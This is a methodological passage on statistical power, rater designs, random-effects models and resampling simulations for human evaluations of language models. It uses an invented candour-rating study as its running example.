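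Researchers who can recruit more people also have to decide how to divide the work. In a nested design, every rater gets a different set of prompts. In a batched design, like the one Steen and Markert used, each small group of raters shares its own set of prompts. Every rater scores both models' outputs, so a rater's harshness cancels out of the comparison between models in all of these designs. The table compares the designs at 600 ratings each, using the variances from the invented study.

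| Design | Raters | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed: three raters score all prompts | 3 | 100 | 0.049 |
| Nested: each rater has 100 prompts of their own | 3 | 300 | 0.046 |
| Batched: 20 groups of three, with five prompts per group | 60 | 100 | 0.028 |
| Nested: each rater has five prompts of their own | 60 | 300 | 0.022 |

Judd and colleagues show that a nested design has more power than a crossed one with the same number of people and responses per person, because it covers many more items. With only three raters the gain is small, and most of the improvement in the table comes from having 60 raters. Steen and Markert compared nested and crossed designs on their own data at equal cost. Simulated nested studies always had more power, especially when there were few ratings overall. In subsamples of the real ratings, nested designs also matched the scores from the full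 study at least as well as crossed designs, and usually better.

This conflicts with the common practice of collecting three ratings of every output. Repeated ratings are useful if the aim is a reliable score for each output, for example to build a dataset. If the aim is to compare two systems, a second rating of the same output is generally less useful than a rating of an output from a new prompt, because only the new prompt reduces the system×item term in the formula.

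Nested designs have drawbacks too. They can require a very large number of items, which is a serious obstacle in psychology, where researchers have to find photographs or write sentences. This matters less in studies of language models because outputs are easy to generate, but realistic prompts for a rare behaviour can be hard to collect. Researchers also have to recruit and instruct every rater, so 60 people who each judge five prompts cost more than three people who each judge a hundred. And if no two people rate the same output, researchers cannot measure how far raters agree. A batched design is a reasonable compromise because it keeps some overlap and still includes many raters.

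Batching also makes the analysis easier. Steen and Markert recommend either a mixed-effects model or averaging until the results are independent. In their design, researchers can compute one average difference for each of the 20 blocks. No rater or article appears in two blocks, so an ordinary test on the 20 averages is valid. Researchers have to plan the blocks in advance, because ratings rarely divide into separate blocks afterwards if crowdworkers may judge as many outputs as they like. If three raters judge everything, there is only one block, so this test can't be run.

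### The dispute over random effects

A mixed-effects model can use all the ratings at once, but researchers must decide which random effects to include. A random intercept captures a rater's general harshness, and a random slope captures a rater's personal preference between the systems. Nearly everyone includes the intercepts, but researchers disagree about whether to include the slopes, which correspond to the interaction terms in the formula.

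Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" model, which includes every random effect the design allows researchers to estimate. They tested it on 100,000 simulated datasets for each of several designs. In designs where every person and every item appeared in both conditions, as in the invented study, models with only random intercepts had false-positive rates of 44% with 12 items and 50% with 24. Maximal models had rates of about 6%. After correction for the extra false positives, the intercepts-only models also had less power than the maximal ones, although their uncorrected power was higher.

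The result follows from the table of terms above. The random intercepts describe variation that cancels out of the gap between systems. A model without random slopes omits the variation that does affect the gap, so it treats one person's repeated judgments as independent evidence about the systems.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that the maximal model can considerably reduce power. They simulated an experiment with 50 people and 20 items in which the effect size did not vary between people or items. The maximal model detected the true effect 36% of the time, against 46% for the model with only random intercepts. The maximal model's false-positive rate was 3%, so it was stricter than necessary. They propose starting with the maximal model and removing random effects as long as the fit does not become clearly worse,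 using a lenient threshold of p = 0.2 instead of 0.05 to avoid removing too much. In their simulations, this procedure gave more power when the slopes varied little, and its false-positive rate was not substantially above the maximal model's highest rate.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Barr and colleagues accept simpler models when the software cannot fit the maximal one, and Matuschek and colleagues agree that leaving out a substantial slope is dangerous. But the question is still open. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a recent study of how people understand foreign accents, describes two predominant philosophies on random slopes, one of fitting the maximal model and one of choosing slopes based on the data.

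The smallest sample of people or items in either set of simulations was ten, so neither covers a study with three raters. With three raters, model selection looks especially risky. Under the variances of the invented study, a test at the 5% level would fail to detect the raters' differing preferences about a third of the time, and a test at the lenient 20% level would fail about a fifth of the time. Researchers who then dropped the term for these differences would again get a standard error of 0.027 or less. They would drop it precisely when the three raters happened to agree more than raters usually do.

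But the maximal model has trouble here too, because three raters give little information about how much people in general vary. If raters' preferences follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation, based on three raters, runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The software may also estimate the variance as exactly zero or report that it could not fit the model properly. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* describes this problem even with 24 items per condition. Its models omit all the random slopes and keep the intercepts, partly to control false positives. The simulations by Barr and colleagues suggest that this protects against false positives only if the slopes really are close to zero.

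A better option for a small study is to take the rater variance from another source, such as a larger study with similar raters and a similar question. If the researchers in the invented study knew from earlier work that the system×rater standard deviation was about 0.05, they could use the usual multiplier of 1.96, and their interval would extend 0.10 to either side instead of 0.15. The result would then depend on whether the earlier raters were comparable, which readers can at least judge for themselves. Card and colleagues similarly used variances from existing datasets in their power simulations for human ratings.

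### Treating the raters as fixed

Researchers with three raters can also decide not to generalise beyond them. They then leave the system×rater term out of the formula, and the standard error of the invented study returns to about 0.027. In a paper on tests of implicit attitudes, Wolsiefer explains that when researchers treat stimuli this way, the results extend to other participants only if exactly the same stimuli are used again. For fixed raters, the equivalent conclusion is that B would probably beat A on other prompts of this kind if the same three people judged them.

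Treating raters as fixed, which limits the conclusion to those particular raters, is sometimes appropriate. If a company's three-person review team decides whether a model ships, no wider population of raters is relevant. The case for fixed raters is also fairly strong when they apply a precise written rule, such as whether a reply contains a phone number, because people who understand the rule should rarely differ. It is much weaker for candour or flattery, where the claim is usually about how people see the model. If a paper treats its raters as fixed and then concludes that "users find B more candid", its uncertainty estimate applies only to those raters and leaves out the variation among users.

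Whichever analysis they choose, the researchers can add one line reporting each rater's result separately, since the average doesn't show whether the raters agree. If the three raters' gaps between B and A are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, the average is 0.05 and all three favour B. If the gaps are 0.17, 0.01 and −0.03, the average is still 0.05, but only because of the first rater.

Agreement among three raters is still weak evidence that other people would agree with them. If each rater were equally likely to favour either model, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. A t-test on the three raters' gaps of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 gives p = 0.10, even though rating noise alone would spread the gaps about that much. A test that counts only which model each rater favours needs six raters in full agreement to get below p = 0.05.

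## Simulations of how often common designs detect a real difference

Six raters can reach significance if they all favour the same model, but how often they will depends on the true gap between the models, the prompts and how much raters differ. For simple designs, a standard formula gives the power. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), an automated study of flattery and undue agreement, used such a formula to plan its sample. It needed 796 observations per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 57%. The formula assumed independent observations, but the final analysis used repeated measures, so the study treated the figure as a rough guide. A simulation can instead generate data with the same structure as the planned study.

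### How to simulate a study

Card and colleagues describe a general version of their simulation with 25 and 100 voters. They assume a true gap and a set of variances, and count only significant results with the right sign. The pseudocode below does this for the invented study. It uses the differences between B's and A's ratings, so the raters' general harshness cancels out.

```
choose the true gap, R raters, N prompts and the standard deviations
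hits = 0
repeat 2,000 times:
    for each rater r:   rater[r]  = random normal(0, sd_rater)
    for each prompt i:  prompt[i] = random normal(0, sd_prompt)
    for each pair (r, i):
        diff[r, i] = gap + rater[r] + prompt[i] + random normal(0, sd_noise)
    estimate, p = planned_test(diff)
    if p <= 0.05 and sign(estimate) = sign(gap):
        hits = hits + 1
power = hits / 2,000
```

In practice, researchers choose the test first, because it determines how detailed the simulated data must be. A test on average ratings needs only simulated differences, whereas an analysis of the five separate categories needs simulated ratings from 1 to 5. The simulation also has to use the same test as the real study, since Matuschek and colleagues found that the choice of random effects alone can change the power considerably.

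Researchers can use the same program to estimate the false-positive rate by setting the gap to zero and counting significant results in either direction. If they store the significant estimates, they can also estimate the exaggeration ratio. In the earlier example of two classifiers that differ by two percentage points, Card and colleagues obtained a ratio of 1.9 with 500 test items and 1.1 with 2,000.

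Power estimates from simulation have sampling error. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used 300 simulated studies per sample size to plan a pairwise listening experiment, and counted a study as successful if it recovered the ranking of the systems. With 60 participants the estimated power was 0.870, with a 95% interval from 0.830 to 0.907, so 60 people may have been enough to meet the target of 0.90. The researchers set a minimum of 80 and recruited 106. Running 10,000 simulations per sample size would have narrowed the interval to less than a percentage point on either side of the estimate.

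### Three raters and 100 items

To simulate ratings on a scale, Card and colleagues needed seven parameters: the baseline rating, the gap between the models, and five variances. The variances describe how much ratings differ between raters and between items, how much the gap differs between raters and between items, and how much noise remains.

Published papers seldom report these variances, so Card and colleagues estimated them from six large datasets, covering tasks such as summarisation, chat and machine translation. The datasets had between 15 and 176 raters and between 50 and 1,997 items. They used these estimates to build two scenarios, with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

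| Standard deviation | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences between the models | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| The gap across items | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Remaining noise in a single rating | 0.16 | 0.26 |

"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" simulated 200 experiments for each combination of raters, items and gap between systems, with every rater scoring every item. The most common design in its survey of EMNLP 2019 was three raters and 100 items. In the high-variance scenario, this design had less than 80% power unless the gap was at least about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is most of a step on a five-point scale. In the low-variance scenario, reaching 80% power for a gap of 0.05 with 100 items still required ten or more ratings per item.

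The variance formula for crossed designs gives nearly the same answers and makes it easier to see where they come from. The next table lists the minimum detectable effects at 80% power, calculated as 2.8 standard errors.

| Raters | Items | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.069 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.055 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
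| 30 | 100 | 0.043 | 0.071 |

As in the invented study, adding raters increases power more than adding items does. With only three raters, a study can't reliably detect a gap of 0.05 however many items it uses, even when variance is low.

The power figures for three raters are too high, because the simulations counted any result more than 1.96 standard errors above zero as significant. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, object that the software's developers advise against using its output this way. The problem is worst with few raters, because the correct threshold is then well above 1.96. In the high-variance scenario with three raters and 100 items, a threshold of 1.96 would produce false positives about 18% of the time. With a threshold that keeps the false positive rate at 5%, the power to detect a gap of 0.2 drops from about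 80% to about 40%.

The scenarios are also open to question. Card and colleagues describe the high-variance values as typical of most of their datasets, but only three of the six have noise close to 0.26, and all three come from one study by Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang. The other three range from 0.12 to 0.16. On the other hand, the estimates appear to contain a separate preference term for each model. If those terms are independent, raters' preferences between two models vary by about 0.16 in the high-variance datasets instead of 0.11. With the item terms adjusted in the same way, a study with three raters and 100 items could detect only gaps of about 0.26 or more.

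### Treating ordered categories as numbers

Card and colleagues simulated ratings that could take any value, which they acknowledge is imperfect. Real raters choose one of five or six categories. Averaging their answers treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not see those steps as equal.

Howcroft and Rieser argue that this assumption wastes power and propose an ordered probit model instead. The model treats each rating as the result of a hidden opinion on a continuous scale, and assumes that these opinions follow a normal distribution. Thresholds divide the scale into categories, so an opinion between the third and fourth thresholds becomes a 4. A better system shifts the opinions upwards. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the categories can have unequal widths.

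They fitted such models to six datasets and used the results to simulate experiments with 3 or 10 ratings per text, 50, 100 or 500 texts per system, and gaps from a quarter of a step to a full step. Each simulated rater saw only 25 texts. They ran each combination 100 times and analysed the same simulated data with both an ordinal and a linear mixed-effects model. The ordinal model always had more power, especially when the variance was high and the gap small. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100.

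This comparison favours the ordinal model because an ordinal model generated the data. Olsson ran a similar simulation in *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data* and called the ordinal probit model's higher power unsurprising for this reason. The ordinary t-test also had more power there than the rank-based Wilcoxon test, even with skewed ratings.

Uneven spacing alone also seems unlikely to produce a gain equivalent to doubling the number of items. Suppose that ratings are clearly skewed, with 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35% in the five categories, and that a better system shifts the hidden opinions slightly. Comparing averages then requires only about 2% more independent ratings than the best ordinal analysis. Part of the remaining difference may come from the p-values. The linear test allowed for the limited number of raters, but the ordinal software relies on a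 normal approximation, which makes significance easier to reach. The smallest simulated gap was a quarter of a step, so the results do not show whether the ordinal test kept its false-positive rate at 5%.

Other simulations support the use of averages. *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable* found that scales with five or more points behaved much like the underlying continuous variable. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* found that rating scales gave modestly less power than continuous measurements, and suggested samples about 25% larger to compensate.

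*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of seven-point ratings of video captions, repeated its main linear analysis with an ordinal model and found that the same effects were significant. This was an easy case for the linear model because the ratings had little skew and did not bunch at either end of the scale. Both analyses also ignored how raters differ in their preferences between conditions, which could matter more than the choice between a linear and an ordinal model.

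In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) argue for using ordinal regression in human-computer interaction. They examined 94 papers from the field's main conference in 2024 and found ten uses of the ordinal models they recommend, compared with 84 t-tests and 71 analyses of variance. They also point out that using a "non-parametric" test doesn't necessarily avoid assuming that ratings are equally spaced. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which they counted 61 times, treats the categories as numbers because it subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences.

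Their strongest argument is that average ratings can put two systems in the wrong order when opinions about one vary more. Suppose the thresholds between the five ratings are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Opinions of A have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1, while opinions of B have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. B has the higher average opinion, but its average rating is 3.79 and A's is 3.93, because the top category cuts off the most enthusiastic opinions. The usual ordinal model would not reliably fix this because it assumes that opinions vary equally for both systems.

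Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, think there is a more basic problem than the one in dispute over averages. In one invented example, Marines and college students report how often they feel sad. The students have the higher average, but the Marines are more likely to answer "always" (30% vs. 20%) and also more likely to answer "never" (40% vs. 5%), so no single number can order the groups. The same problem would arise with a model that is usually candid but occasionally extremely flattering, and counting the ratings in each category would reveal it.

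In a study with three raters and a five-point scale, having so few raters is probably a more serious problem than the choice between a linear and an ordinal model. Fitting both models takes little work, and a conclusion that holds under only one of them is fragile.

### How many pairwise judgments are enough

Pairwise choices avoid the question of whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. Lee's rule for the number of judgments needed, 2.63 divided by the square of the preference margin, follows from a normal approximation. The margin must be 1.96 standard errors from zero for significance, plus another 1.28 for 90% power. The variance of a nearly even choice is about a quarter, so the constant is (1.96 + 1.28)²/4. The earlier figure of 731 judgments for a margin of 0.06 comes from Lee's example of a pilot in which 56% of 50 judgments favour one model.

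Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Among the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments that were not ties, six (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. That share is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 34% even if the pairs were independent. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which requires about 506 judgments. The median across all 34 pairs was 0.32, which requires only 26, though Lee attributes this larger margin partly to people paying more attention to pairs with a clear winner.

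Allocating the judgments better helps little. Lee proves that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no scheme for dividing judgments among them does substantially better in the worst case than dividing them in proportion to how common each type is. Lee recommends curated prompts instead. This recommendation is best supported by Lee's comparison of the same pairs of models, in which preferences varied less between prompts on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Chatbot Arena. Lee's stated reason is that MT-Bench produces larger margins, but the summary figures don't support this. The median margin is 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Chatbot Arena, and 20% of MT-Bench pairs have margins of 0.10 or less.

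Lee notes that independent judgments are a best case. Lee checked for correlation between judgments of the same prompt and found almost none. But prompts in Chatbot Arena rarely repeat, so the test had few such judgments to compare, and it did not cover correlation between judgments by the same person.

That correlation can substantially reduce power in a small study. Suppose three raters make the 731 judgments, and people's rates of preferring B vary around 56% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The 731 judgments then carry about as much information as 210 independent ones, and power falls from 90% to about 40%. If 73 people made about ten judgments each, the total would carry about as much information as 670 independent judgments. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly found that p-values rise when a simulation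 accounts for each rater's behaviour across items.

### Intervals for yes/no labels

A power simulation is only as reliable as the test it uses, and the usual test for yes/no labels has trouble with small samples. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked how well this approximation works with 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets per rate at each sample size, and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true rate. The standard interval did so 92.5% of the time with 100 observations and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

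The standard interval contains the true rate 92.5% of the time on average, but it misses much more often when the behaviour is rare. If a model flatters users in 2% of its replies, about 13% of samples of 100 replies will contain no flattery. The interval then runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is only about 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate. It contains every rate that a normal-approximation test would not reject when the standard error is calculated from that rate. If raters find no flattery in 20 replies, the interval runs from 0% to 16%. Their Bayesian alternative starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After s positive labels out of n, its interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. For 0 out of 20, this is nearly identical to Wilson's.

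For comparisons of two models on the same prompts, they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the pairing, because all the non-Bayesian methods they tried had poor coverage in small samples. For questions that are correlated because they share a passage of text, only a Bayesian model that grouped questions by passage had the right coverage at every sample size. Labels from the same rater also form groups, so the same advice should apply, although a crossed design would need a model with both raters and items.

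The tests favored the Bayesian intervals because the true rates came from the same distribution that the intervals assumed, which guarantees correct average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones. The Wilson interval doesn't assume any distribution of true rates and also did well, which is a good reason to use it for a single rate. None of these intervals corrects for having too few raters if the analysis treats their labels as independent.

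### Choosing the gap and the variances

The inputs are the weakest part of every power simulation, because researchers can make almost any design look adequate by assuming a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.05.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, but a pilot of that size gives only a rough estimate. If 28 of 50 judgments favour B, the 95% interval for the preference rate runs from about 42% to 69%. At the top of that range, 74 judgments would be enough, while rates below 50% would mean that raters prefer A. A pilot that overestimates the margin also leads to a study that is too small. When the true rate is 56%, about one in four pilots of 50 judgments will have at least 31 in B's favour. A result of 31 implies that 183 judgments are enough, but the real power with 183 is about 37%.

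It is safer to choose the gap on other grounds, such as the smallest difference that would change a decision. A pilot is more useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating the variances, if it has enough raters. With ten raters, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of their preferences still runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Three raters give a far worse estimate, so a pilot should have many people rate a few items each. Researchers who want to add the pilot ratings to the main study should decide this before seeing the results, because deciding afterwards amounts to an extra look at the data.

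Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of values, and their published code includes scripts for estimating variances and simulating rating studies. The table gives approximate power for ten raters and 100 prompts at three values of the variance in raters' preferences, taken from the low-variance scenario, the invented study and the high-variance scenario. The other variances are those of the invented study.

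| True gap | Raters' preferences vary by 0.04 | By 0.07 | By 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46% | 32% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 85% | 62% |
| 0.15 | over 99% | 99% | 92% |

A single calculation with the middle values and a gap of 0.10 would have given 85% and looked reassuring. The whole table lets researchers who can afford only ten raters state in advance that they expect to detect a gap of 0.15, may miss one of 0.10, and will more likely than not miss one of 0.05.

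## Resampling from datasets with many ratings per item

A power simulation like those of Card and colleagues requires researchers to assume variances and, usually, normal distributions. A large dataset of real ratings lets them avoid some of this guesswork. They draw thousands of small studies from it, for instance 50 items with five ratings each, and count how often these give the right conclusion. The drawn ratings keep features that a formula leaves out, such as a rater who calls everything offensive. To know which conclusion is right, researchers either create two artificial systems, one slightly worse than the other, or treat the result from the full dataset as the truth.

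Most of the work with artificial systems concerns a different task from the candour study. People label fixed texts, for example by marking comments as toxic, and researchers score a model by how closely its labels match the human labels. The raters never judge the models being compared, which affects how much of the resulting advice applies to ratings of model outputs.

### A system and its disturbed copy

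*Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulator that much of this work is based on. For each item, the simulator draws an average rating and a spread, then draws K human ratings around that average. System A's ratings come from the same distribution, so A imitates the human population perfectly. System B is a copy of A, except that each item's average moves up or down by a random amount of at most ε. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.1, the typical shift is 0.05. A is better by construction, and a good test should detect the difference.

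The simulator then estimates how large a difference could arise by chance. It pools A's and B's ratings for each item and redraws both systems' ratings from the pool, which removes the real difference. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of pooled comparisons with a difference at least as large as in the original ones, averaged over all runs. This average is related to statistical power but is not the same thing. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about 75% power in a one-sided test.

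Wein and colleagues used the simulator to compare ways of estimating a p-value from a single test set of 1,000 items with five ratings each. With ε = 0.05, keeping only the first rating of each item gave an error of about 0.06 in the p-value, larger than the usual significance threshold, even with the best scoring method. Resampling the items and keeping all five ratings reduced the error to under 0.002.

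B's shifts go up as often as down, so B's average rating is about the same as A's. A study that compared only average ratings, like the candour study, would find no difference at any sample size. The simulator measures how well a study can detect that B matches people less closely than A does on individual items.

### Why five to ten ratings per item can be too few

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) fitted the simulator to seven datasets, mostly of offensive or hateful text, and found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few. Their main score was the mean absolute error, which is the distance between a system's average rating of an item and the human average, averaged over all items. With 1,000 items, a study needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance on this score.

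The total number of ratings required varied widely between datasets. With ε = 0.1, a dataset of toxic comments needed 2,000 ratings (20 items with 100 ratings each), while a dataset of tweets about Brexit needed 100,000. With ε = 0.05, no total tested was enough for the Brexit dataset. For six of the seven datasets, the sufficient design with the fewest total ratings at ε = 0.1 had 100 ratings per item. For the seventh, a hate speech dataset, it had 10.

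Homan and colleagues conclude that the best split between items and ratings per item depends on the score. If researchers count the items on which system A comes closer to the human average than system B, they should prefer more items, because small errors in an average rarely change which system wins. The detailed results only partly support this. At ε = 0.1, 100 ratings per item was also best for counting wins in six datasets. At ε = 0.2, the best number of ratings per item was lower for counting wins than for mean absolute error in five of the seven datasets.

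### Splitting a fixed budget

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (*Forest vs Tree*, 2026) extended the simulator to labels without a natural order and asked how to divide a fixed number of ratings, N×K, between the number of items (N) and the ratings per item (K). They compared totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 per item. They drew B's answers to each item from a mixture of the human distribution and a random one, with ε setting the proportion.

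The table gives the designs with the fewest total ratings that have an average p-value of at most 0.05 at ε = 0.3. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the share of model and human answers in each category, so it also depends on whether 55% or 95% of people chose the most common answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Ratings per item |
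|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive text, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, five categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, twelve categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

An invented example shows why the two scores favour different designs. Suppose 80% of people would call each item safe. System A answers "safe" 80% of the time and system B 70%. Researchers can afford 1,000 human ratings and collect the same number of answers from each system. The next table gives the expected difference between A's and B's scores, divided by its standard error. A higher figure means the difference is easier to detect.

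| Ratings per item | Items | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | about 0 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |

With 25 ratings per item, the majority is nearly always "safe" for people, for A and for B. Both systems therefore score close to 100% on the majority vote, which hides the difference between 80% and 70%. Total variation still shows this difference, because as the number of ratings per item grows, A's distance from the human shares falls towards zero while B's stays near 0.10. With only five ratings per item, both distances are mostly chance variation, so the last column drops before it rises.

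Pandita and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. On data modelled on Toxicity, with 2,500 ratings in total, A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rating per item, 56% with 25 and 23% with 250. For total variation, p-values generally rose until about ten ratings per item, then fell.

In simulations with unbalanced categories, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy rose with the number of categories, from 1 with two categories to 80 with twelve. When opinion is spread over twelve categories, it takes many ratings to identify the most common one.

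Some of the recommended designs use very few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers eight comments, and the design with 240 ratings per item covers a single tweet. These designs work in the simulator because the disturbance is equally strong on every item, so almost any item is enough to detect it. A real model may fail on sarcasm and do well on everything else, and a study of eight comments could easily miss that. The simulations probably overstate how far researchers can cut the number of items.

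The case for many ratings also depends on p-values. For total variation, designs with one to eight ratings per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals. This doesn't refute the finding, because a narrow interval is of little use if the gap shrinks too. But researchers who mainly want a precise score might choose a different design.

Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for general readers, that reliable results often require more than ten raters per item, but that accuracy usually benefits more from extra items than from extra raters. In three of the five datasets, the cheapest design for accuracy had one rating per item.

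Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, which used all real ratings, also found that the right number of ratings per item depends on how the model is scored. The study trained models on subsamples of 3 to 100 judgments per item, drawn from a dataset with 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another. About ten judgments per item gave most of the possible improvement in matching the distribution of human answers, but models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about.

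### Keeping track of who gave each rating

All the simulations based on Wein and colleagues' method treat ratings of different items as independent, even though the same people usually rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a May 2026 paper by the *Forest vs Tree* team, replaced the fitted distributions with real ratings and compared three ways of sampling them.

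| Sampling scheme | How it draws a small study | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Raters tracked | Draws items, then one set of raters, and uses those raters' labels on every item | DICES |
| Raters not tracked | Draws items, then a new set of raters for each item | DICES, Toxicity, D3code |
| Batches | Draws batches of items, then one set of raters for each batch | Toxicity |

DICES is the only one of the three datasets that allows full tracking, because all 123 of its raters judged the safety of all 350 conversations. Toxicity has 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters, who worked in batches of 20 comments. D3code has 4,554 items and 4,309 raters. All draws are with replacement, so the same item or rater can appear more than once. System A gets a new draw of human labels for the same items. System B gets another draw, in which a fraction ε of the labels is then randomly perturbed.

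On DICES with ε = 0.3, accuracy first reached significance with 5,000 ratings, 40 for each of 125 conversations. The p-value was 0.045 when the analysis tracked who gave each rating and 0.019 when it didn't. Under the normal approximation, these correspond to about 77% and 90% power, so ignoring rater identity would considerably overstate the study's power. With ε = 0.2, the analysis without rater tracking reached significance at 25,000 ratings, while the one with tracking didn't reach it even at 50,000.

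Tracking raises the p-values, as the crossed variance formula predicts, because adding items does not average out a rater's habits. But the size of the effect may differ in a study like the one on candour. This simulation draws separate raters for A and B, so general strictness does not cancel between them the way it does when the same people rate both systems.

Sampling in batches had a larger effect. On Toxicity, with accuracy as the metric, the simulation required 500 ratings without batches and 2,500 with them. The best design had one rating per item in both cases. In a batch, one person labels 20 comments in a row, so 500 ratings come from only about 25 draws of a rater.

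The fivefold increase is imprecise because the simulation tried only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The required budget was between 250 and 500 without batches and between 1,000 and 2,500 with them, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. With the same four budgets, the requirement for mean absolute error only doubled.

These results also complicate the rule that, for accuracy, it is best to have many items with few ratings each. One rating per item was still best on Toxicity, but the most efficient design for accuracy had 40 ratings per item on DICES and 100 on D3code. *Forest vs Tree* had recommended one and two, respectively. Tracking cannot explain the change, because 40 was also best in the untracked simulation of DICES. The likely cause is that the two simulators generate the labels and disturb B differently. A majority vote hides a small shift in the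 ratings of an item on which most people agree, but it can magnify a shift that changes the majority on a closely divided item. The best split for accuracy therefore depends on what kind of errors the worse model makes.

High values of K are also less informative than they look when the original data have few raters. Each Toxicity comment has five ratings, so a simulated study with 20 per comment uses each label about four times and cannot show what 15 new raters would have added. When the researchers reduced DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those of Toxicity, which suggests that the size of the rater pool explains some of the differences between datasets.

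### Rankings of real systems

Translation researchers have resampled ratings of real outputs, which is closer to the task in the candour study. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) simulated smaller rating projects from professional translators' judgments. For English to German, a project needed 951 ratings per system to reach a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.9 with the full results. Comparisons were more accurate when the same raters judged different systems' translations of the same sentences.

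Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied such assignments by collecting nearly 140,000 ratings of segments translated from English into German and Chinese, covering 181 documents and 13 to 15 systems per language. For each document, three professional translators from a pool of six or seven marked the errors in every translation. Riley and colleagues then drew smaller studies from these ratings and compared them in pairs. They measured the probability that every significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in the other.

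Rankings were much more stable when the same rater scored all the translations of a document. For German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with distributing the translations freely. As in the candour study, a rater's harshness affects every item being compared, so it cancels out.

At equal cost, one rating per translation was also consistently better than two ratings of half as many documents. *Forest vs Tree* gives seemingly opposite advice because its raters' labels are the answer key, and extra ratings make that key more accurate. When raters instead score outputs to compare systems, new items are worth more than repeated ratings, as Steen and Markert also found for summaries.

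This is not an argument for using fewer raters, however. Riley and colleagues drew single and double ratings from the same small pool, so collecting a second rating did not increase the number of raters.

The evidence on dividing the workload is less clear. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for German, but for Chinese the rankings were more stable when one rater did most of the work in each group of documents. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to noisy judgments of individual documents, since raters disagreed about those but mostly agreed on the overall ranking. They still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training. Stability alone is a poor reason to rely on one rater, because a biased rater can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

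Rankings can require far more raters when the judgments come from the public. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* collected over 120,000 comparisons of speech synthesis systems from 1,915 people. The study drew smaller groups of raters and compared the resulting rankings with the full one. Reaching a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of at least 0.95 took about 200 raters with five systems and about 100 with seven. With 200 raters, it also took around 1,000 sentences. At the study's average of about 60 comparisons per person, 100 to 200 raters would supply roughly 6,000 to 12,500 judgments.

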